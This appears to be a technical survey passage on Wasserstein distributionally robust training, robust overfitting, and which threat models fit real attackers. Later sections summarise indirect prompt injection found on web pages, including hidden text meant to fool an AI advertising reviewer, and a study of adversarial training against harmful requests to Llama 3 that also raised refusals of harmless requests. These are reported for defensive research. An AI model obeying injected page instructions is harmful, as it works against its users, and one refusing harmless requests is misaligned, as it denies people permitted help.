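During long adversarial training, accuracy on attacked test images often peaks and then declines, even as the network keeps improving on attacked training images. This decline, called robust overfitting, usually starts soon after the first reduction in the learning rate. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, found that the method of Bui's team also overfits in this way. They attribute the problem largely to sampling error, so they add a separate allowance for that error to the Wasserstein ball.

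Their adversary acts in two stages. It first moves the training distribution $P_n$ to some $Q'$ within Wasserstein distance $\rho$, and then replaces $Q'$ by any $Q$ whose Kullback-Leibler divergence from it is small:

$$U=\Big\{Q:\ \text{some } Q' \text{ satisfies } W_p(P_n,Q')\le\rho\ \text{ and }\ \mathrm{KL}(Q'\,\|\,Q)\le\gamma\Big\}.$$

A Kullback-Leibler ball around the sample contains no $P$ with a density. Here, however, the adversary can first spread each example's mass over a small region, so the divergence from the resulting $Q'$ to $P$ can be finite. $U$ can therefore contain $P$ even when the Wasserstein ball alone is too small to contain it.

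### A certificate that covers the data space

Theorem 3 of Liu and colleagues bounds the probability that this fails. Let $m(u)$ be the number of balls of radius $u$ needed to cover the space of examples. Then

$$\Pr\Big(R(P,f)\le\sup_{Q\in U}R(Q,f)\ \text{for all } f\Big)\ge1-\Big(\frac4u\Big)^{m(u)}e^{-\gamma n},\qquad u=\Big(\frac{\rho}{\mathrm{diam}(Z)+1}\Big)^p.$$

The proof covers the set of all distributions on the data space with about $(4/u)^{m(u)}$ representatives. These suffice because a distribution is determined, up to a small error, by how much mass it puts in each of the $m(u)$ balls. If a representative's divergence from $P$ exceeds $\gamma$, a large-deviation result bounds the probability that the sample resembles it by $e^{-\gamma n}$. Adding up these bounds gives the theorem.

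Because $P$ lies in $U$, the certificate holds for every loss function at once. It needs no Lipschitz constant and does not depend on the number of weights in the network. It replaces the covering number of the loss class with that of the data space, which can be far larger.

Liu and colleagues did not evaluate the certificate for their networks, but it is easy to see how demanding it is. They use $p=1$ and $\gamma=0.1$, and CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so $\gamma n=5{,}000$. With colour values between 0 and 1, distance in the maximum norm and $\rho=8/255$, the required ball radius is $u=4/255$. The probability bound is then informative only if

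$$m(u)<\frac{5{,}000}{\log 255}\approx900.$$

Two images can share such a ball only if none of their colour values differ by more than 8/255, which is rarely true of two different photographs. Nine hundred balls are therefore far too few. Accounting for the large distance that Liu and colleagues assign to label changes would make the balls smaller still.

They argue that the condition is more practical than it looks because natural images vary in far fewer directions than they have pixels. For CIFAR-10, the number of directions is about 26 by one estimate. But a crude count for a 26-dimensional cube with sides of length 1 still gives about $32^{26}$ balls, or $10^{39}$, which would require more than $10^{40}$ training images.

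The certified risk also has a positive lower bound, because the Kullback-Leibler stage lets the adversary put a share $1-e^{-\gamma}$ of the mass anywhere in the data space. For $\gamma=0.1$ this share is 9.5%, so the certified risk is at least 9.5% of the maximum loss, even for a network with no loss on any training example.

A second theorem covers pointwise attacks of size $\varepsilon$. It requires training with a Wasserstein radius of $\varepsilon+\sigma$, and $\sigma$ replaces $\rho$ in the formula for $u$. In the main experiments, the training and test budgets are both 8/255, so $\sigma=0$ and the theorem gives no guarantee.

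### How much overfitting remains

The training algorithm is a much simpler approximation. It alters the images in each batch using the method of Bui's team, then gives more weight to those with high losses, within the Kullback-Leibler budget. For example, if half the altered images have loss 0 and half have loss 1, the algorithm with $\gamma=0.1$ raises the weight of the high-loss half from 50% to about 71%. Unlike the adversary in the theorem, it cannot put probability on new points in the Kullback-Leibler stage, so the loss it computes is not the certified upper bound.

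Liu and colleagues trained each network for 200 epochs with three random seeds and tested it under ten-step pointwise attacks of size 8/255. They also tested an earlier method, HR, which reweights images altered by a pointwise adversary. The table gives accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 test images for ResNet-18, a fairly small network, and for a 28-layer WideResNet.

| Training method | ResNet-18, best epoch | ResNet-18, last epoch | WideResNet, best epoch | WideResNet, last epoch |
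|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | 52.91% | 45.16% | 55.64% | 48.81% |
| Distributional, Bui and colleagues | 53.23% | 46.60% | 55.82% | 49.01% |
| Pointwise with reweighting (HR) | 51.23% | 47.32% | 52.45% | 48.45% |
| Distributional with reweighting | 51.95% | 48.58% | 53.87% | 51.26% |

They measure robust overfitting by the drop from the best to the last epoch, not by the gap between training and test accuracy, which Chu measured in 2026 for small networks under pointwise attacks. For ResNet-18, the combined method reduces the drop from 7.8 points to 3.4. Most of this reduction comes from reweighting. Adding it to pointwise training lowers the drop from 7.8 points to 3.9, while distributional training alone lowers it only to 6.6. On CIFAR-100 the improvement is smaller, from 7.5 points to 5.9.

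The combined method has the highest accuracy at the last epoch, 48.58% on ResNet-18, but the distributional method without reweighting reaches 53.23% if stopped at its best epoch. The best-epoch figures are slightly optimistic, because finding that epoch requires looking at test accuracy, whereas a learner would have to use separate validation images. The combined method is also 1.5 points less accurate on unperturbed images than pointwise training, and takes about 13% more computing time.

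Training with a larger budget than the attack uses, as the second theorem suggests, improved robustness. Raising the training budget from 8/255 to 12/255 increased the combined method's accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 from 44.06% to 46.87%. But ordinary pointwise training improved by a similar amount, from 41.62% to 44.48%, so the result does not specifically support the certificate. The larger budget also reduced the combined method's accuracy on unperturbed images from 83.3% to 76.3%.

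## Which perturbation model describes real attackers

Researchers who test robust networks decide how the attacker may behave, but the defender of a deployed system cannot. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, asked whether the usual rules for attackers match any real threat. In well over fifty papers on defences, the attacker receives a random input from the data distribution and has a pointwise budget for changing it. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service where an attacker would need the changed input to be indistinguishable from the original, and found none.

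### What each model assumes

| | Pointwise budget | Shared Wasserstein budget |
|---|---|---|
| What the budget limits | The distance each input moves | The average distance, or average $p$-th power, over all inputs |
| Who chooses the inputs to attack | Nobody: the attacker alters every input that $P$ supplies | The attacker, who sees the whole distribution |
| Whether labels can change | No | Only if the metric gives label changes a finite cost |
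| What the attacker knows | The model | The model and $P$ |

Both models assume an attacker with complete knowledge, because both take a maximum over every perturbation the budget allows. A robust bound therefore still holds for an attacker who guesses within the budget, though it is pessimistic. It does not apply to perturbations outside the budget.

Most test-time attacks leave the true label unchanged. For example, a disguised spam message is still spam. A metric that allows label changes better describes drift in what the labels mean or disagreement among annotators.

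### When every input must pass inspection

The pointwise model fits best when an inspector checks each input and rejects any that looks altered. Leaving other images unchanged doesn't help an attacker get a heavily altered one past the inspector, so a budget shared across images would count attacks that the inspector stops. A small limit also keeps the true label unchanged, which lets researchers score altered inputs automatically. *RobustBench* (2020), the paper behind the public collection of robust networks, calls robustness to small $\ell_r$ changes necessary but not sufficient, and lists uses outside security, such as transfer learning and interpretability.

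Many attackers don't need to hide their changes. In examples from Gilmer and colleagues, viewers of a pirated sports broadcast accept visible changes to the picture, and a thief can show a stolen phone's camera anything. A spammer writes the message from scratch, so there is no original to stay close to. Some attackers have to preserve the content of a particular image or avoid looking suspicious, but even these constraints allow large changes in pixel values.

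An attacker may not need to perturb an input at all. If a classifier errs on 5% of ordinary inputs, someone who submits 60 random ones has a 95% chance of finding at least one error. Adversarial training that raises the ordinary error rate makes such errors easier to find. Ian Goodfellow, who coauthored the paper, preferred to weight errors on ordinary and adversarial inputs by how often attackers appear. In one comparison, a robust network was worth using only if attackers who followed the assumed rules appeared at least 7.1% of the time.

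### When attackers supply only a few inputs

A shared budget can accommodate the spammer and the phone thief. Suppose that attackers supply a share $s$ of all inputs and can submit anything, so that the data follow $Q=(1-s)P+sA$ for some distribution $A$. Leaving the share $1-s$ in place and moving the rest gives

$$W_p(P,Q)\le s^{1/p}\,\mathrm{diam}(Z).$$

With $s=0.01$ and a diameter of 1, the Wasserstein distance is at most 0.01 for $p=1$ and 0.1 for $p=2$. A pointwise budget would have to equal the diameter to cover the same attackers. The shared budget also suits natural drift, such as that caused by the faulty sensor that motivated Lee and Raginsky, because a new camera or a change in weather may alter some images a lot and others hardly at all.

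But the guarantee concerns an average. If the worst-case error rate over the ball is 5% and attackers supply 1% of the inputs, every one of their inputs may succeed. The average doesn't constrain an attacker who gets one query and needs one success, and such an attacker has no other inputs on which to save perturbation budget. The pointwise risk is also an average, as Gilmer and colleagues point out, so it offers little protection against an attacker who picks a vulnerable starting point. Protecting a particular input requires a certificate for that input.

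### Limited funds or profitable attacks

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) argues that threat models should be based on costs. If distance measures money, the choice between the two models depends on how attackers pay for their work.

Suppose that causing an error costs \$10 on 10% of inputs, \$40 on another 10%, and \$200 on the rest. A group that can spend an average of \$5 per input can cause errors on the cheapest 20%. If attackers instead act independently and earn \$50 per error, they attack the inputs that cost less than \$50, which are the same 20%. A $W_1$ radius of \$5 and a pointwise budget of \$50 therefore give the same error rate.

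Now suppose a new defence makes every input cost \$45 to attack, which is more than before for the cheap inputs and less for the others. The group can afford errors on only 11% of inputs, but the independent attackers profit on every input, so their error rate rises to 100%. A shared budget describes attackers with limited funds. If each success covers its own cost, a fixed penalty per unit of cost is a better description, as in the penalised training of Sinha and colleagues. For a loss that only counts errors, this penalty acts as a pointwise limit on cost.

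The resources an attack requires are hard to measure. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the winning team used the fewest queries, 320, but was the last of the leading teams to submit. The third-place team used 608 queries and submitted first. Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that counting queries leaves out the attacker's time and expertise. They also reviewed 88 papers on adversarial machine learning from leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only three gave a cost in dollars, and none included human effort.

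### Attacks on deployed systems

The same team searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that stemmed from adversarial examples or gradient computations. A security company then gave them data on some 9,000 web pages that its phishing detector could not confidently classify in July 2022. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the training set. Among the others they examined, they found evasion techniques known for decades.

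This evidence is incomplete because the sample excluded pages that the detector confidently accepted. It is also hard to tell from a finished page how its maker designed it. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers may compute gradients without anyone being able to prove it.

Later work mostly agrees that the attacks studied in research differ from those used in practice. *FRAME* (2025) classifies 52% of the attacks in its research dataset as white-box, meaning that the attacker knows the model's internals. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) notes that people who try to fool vision systems typically use crude means such as a mask. For systems that detect network intrusions, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) adds that outsiders can't see the model's gradients or query it freely. Hiding gradients is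 not a complete defence, however, because some attacks don't need them. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who tries random changes and keeps the best one.

Systems built on language models face indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in a web page or document that the model will read. Google's *AI threats in the wild* (2026) reports a search for known injection patterns in a web archive that adds two to three billion pages a month. Many of the injections were pranks, attempts to promote sites in search, or requests that AI systems stay away. The malicious ones were mostly unsophisticated, but their number rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google expects further growth as AI systems become more valuable targets and automation makes attacks cheaper.

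Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, published by the security firm Palo Alto Networks in March 2026, describes more serious attempts, including a scam page with hidden text meant to get it past an AI advertising reviewer. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed success against a deployed reviewer. Both companies sell or run defences, and both searches could find only the kinds of injection they were designed to detect.

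None of these attackers appears to stay within a small $\ell_r$ limit. They choose their targets and care about cost, as the distributional model assumes, but nothing in the reports suggests that they divide a common budget. There is also no reason for the budget to stay constant. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes prompt injection as a problem that nobody solves once and for all, but a bound with a fixed radius covers only attacks within that radius.

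### Attacks that training did not anticipate

A pointwise model might still be useful if training against it also protected against other attacks. Kang, Sun and colleagues tested this in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019), using 48 adversarially trained networks on 100 classes of ImageNet photographs. Besides the usual norm-bounded attacks, they used simulated fog and snow, warping, and changes to compressed images. Their score is a network's accuracy under an attack as a percentage of the best accuracy that adversarial training against that attack achieves. The last column averages the scores for six attacks not used to train these networks.

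| Training | Score, maximum-norm attack | Average score, six other attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| Maximum norm, budget 4 | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| Maximum norm, budget 8 | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| Maximum norm, budget 16 | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| Maximum norm, budget 32 | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| Euclidean norm, budget 2,400 | 79.6 | 50.7 |

Moderate pointwise training tripled the score against unforeseen attacks. In maximum-norm training, raising the budget above 8 lowered the score. Euclidean training scored higher than maximum-norm training, so both the norm and the budget mattered.

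Kang and colleagues did not test training against a Wasserstein ball. The closest evidence comes from *Lagrangian Objective Function Leads to Improved Unforeseen Attack Generalization in Adversarial Training* (2021), which penalises perturbations during training. The resulting networks were more robust to unforeseen attacks than networks trained with a leading rival method. This supports using a penalty but does not show that sharing a budget across inputs caused the improvement.

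### The ground cost

Both models depend on the ground cost, which assigns a size to each change in an example. If the ground cost ranks changes badly, averaging it over examples does not help. For instance, shifting a 28-by-28-pixel black-and-white checkerboard sideways by one pixel has size 1 in the maximum norm and 28 in the Euclidean norm, although a person may not notice the shift.

People's reactions to phishing pages show the same problem. In *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) asked 470 participants to judge screenshots of web pages. Participants noticed added typing errors more readily than a new background image, even though the background changes far more of the page. Participants also recognised real phishing pages that had evaded a commercial detector more easily than ordinary phishing pages. These attackers had to meet two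 separate requirements, evading the detector and deceiving the user, and pixel distance does not measure either of them.

Increasing the perturbation budget cannot make up for a poor metric. Gilmer and colleagues tested a network that had the best maximum-norm robustness on handwritten digits at the time. When they altered only the background of each image, the network's accuracy fell to zero. Drawing a line across the image also caused misclassification, after a median of six attempts. The digits remained legible, but the changes were so large that a pointwise ball big enough to include them would also contain images of other digits.

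A $W_1$ ball has this problem even at small radii. Suppose labels are fixed and every image of a 3 lies at distance 5 from some image of an 8. With a radius of 0.1, the adversary can change 2% of all the data from 3s into 8s while keeping the label 3. A perfect classifier calls these images 8s, so the worst-case risk counts them as errors. For a $W_2$ ball of the same radius, the share is 0.04%. A pointwise budget of 0.1 creates no such conflict, which is an advantage of the pointwise model when the metric does not reflect meaning.

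A better ground cost would assign small values to harmless shifts and large values to changes of meaning. If a change has zero ground cost, both adversaries can apply it to every input at any budget, so the two models differ only in how they treat the other changes.

### Distances between texts

Text cannot change by arbitrarily small amounts. Edit distance, one simple metric, counts the word insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into another. Under this metric, a pointwise budget below 1 allows no change. A $W_1$ radius of 0.1 allows a one-word change in 10% of prompts, and a $W_2$ radius of 0.1 allows it in 1%.

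Because of this minimum distance, any edit incurs a penalty of at least $\lambda$. If losses lie between 0 and $M$, an edit raises the loss by at most $M$, so the adversary gains nothing by editing when $\lambda\ge M$. The optimal multiplier is therefore at most $M$ for every radius and every $p$, and Lee and Raginsky's bound no longer grows without limit as the radius shrinks to zero. For $p=1$ and an edit distance of at most 1,000, stopping Dudley's integral at $M$ makes the multiplier term in their bound about $70M/\sqrt n$.

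Edit distance is a poor measure of how much a text's meaning changes. Inserting "not" can reverse an instruction with one edit, while a faithful translation may replace every word. The usual alternative is to represent words as numerical vectors, called embeddings, and measure the distance between them. This makes gradients available, but most points between two embeddings don't correspond to any word, and the distances depend on the model that produced the embeddings.

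Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) show in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* that a model trained to refuse harmful requests under worst-case changes to its embeddings alone may still comply when someone rephrases or translates the request. They used a second language model to generate natural prompts likely to lead to a given harmful response, then applied embedding perturbations to those prompts during training. They want the model to avoid harmful output whatever the prompt, whereas the classifier is meant to keep the same label under small changes.

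The table gives the share of 100 harmful behaviours that at least one of five attacks elicited from Llama 3 8B.

| Training | Behaviours elicited by at least one attack |
|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 100% |
| Embedding perturbations only | 88% |
| Generated prompts only | 88% |
| Generated prompts with embedding perturbations | 36% |

Each kind of training left weaknesses that the combination reduced. But the combination also made the model refuse harmless requests more often. Its score on a test of whether it answers such requests fell from 0.66 to 0.46, the same score as with embedding perturbations alone.

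Hu and colleagues' method, which they call distributional, uses no Wasserstein ball. Their theorem assumes that the distributions of generated and real prompts differ by at most $\epsilon$ in total variation, averaged over harmful responses, and that losses are at most $M$ in absolute value. The risks on generated and real prompts then differ by at most $2M\epsilon$. Total variation ignores how far apart two prompts are, so the result doesn't require choosing a metric on prompts, but the generator must match the real distribution closely.

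### A Wasserstein ball for human preferences

*Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri et al., 2025) applies a Wasserstein ball to language models. Direct preference optimization trains a model on examples that each contain a prompt, two responses and a label for the response people prefer. The adversary may change any of these. The method is meant to handle users whose preferences differ from those in the training data, so it models drift rather than attack.

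For models whose log-probabilities are linear in fixed features, up to normalisation, Xu and colleagues bound the distance between the learned parameters and the best robust ones by order $n^{-1/4}$, whereas the ordinary method achieves $n^{-1/2}$. At the slower rate, halving the error takes 16 times as much data instead of 4. The rate is slower because the proof first bounds a difference in risk by order $1/\sqrt n$, then uses strong convexity to bound the squared distance between the parameters, not the distance itself, by that amount. Xu and colleagues leave open whether a better analysis could recover the faster rate.

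The proof sketch uses Hoeffding's inequality, which on its own does not apply to parameters chosen from the data. A covering argument would extend the result to such parameters by adding a complexity term, without changing the rate in $n$ when the number of parameters is fixed.

In practice, the Wasserstein method replaces the worst case with the ordinary loss plus a penalty on its gradient with respect to the example. In a test with GPT-2, training preferences emphasised fear and test preferences shifted towards anger. Ordinary training got worse under this shift, while the Wasserstein method and a Kullback-Leibler version, which reweights the examples, stayed stable. On an instruction-following benchmark, a three-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.55 with ordinary training, 0.62 with the Wasserstein penalty and 0.74 with reweighting. Reweighting existing examples therefore helped more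 on this benchmark than moving them.

### Corrupted training data

An attacker may also tamper with the training set, which is called poisoning. The learner then trains on a corrupted sample $P_n'$ instead of the clean $P_n$, though the test inputs can be ordinary. A pointwise budget for test inputs does not describe this, because the attacker can insert new examples and corrupt labels.

A Wasserstein ball can still give a bound. If $W_p(P_n,P_n')\le\eta$, the clean sample lies in the ball of radius $\eta$ around the corrupted one. Combining this with the ordinary generalization bound gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$ and for every $f$ in $F$,

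$$R(P,f)\le R_\eta(P_n',f)+\frac{24\,C(F)}{\sqrt n}+M\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

This includes the hypothesis that the learner selects from the corrupted data. If the attacker replaces 1% of the examples and the space of labeled examples has diameter 1, $\eta=0.01$ is enough for $p=1$. To also guard against test-time shifts of size $\rho$, the learner needs a radius of $\rho+\eta$.

The metric must assign a finite distance to label changes here, even if the true labels never change at test time. The learner must also know a bound on the corruption, which it cannot infer from the corrupted sample alone.
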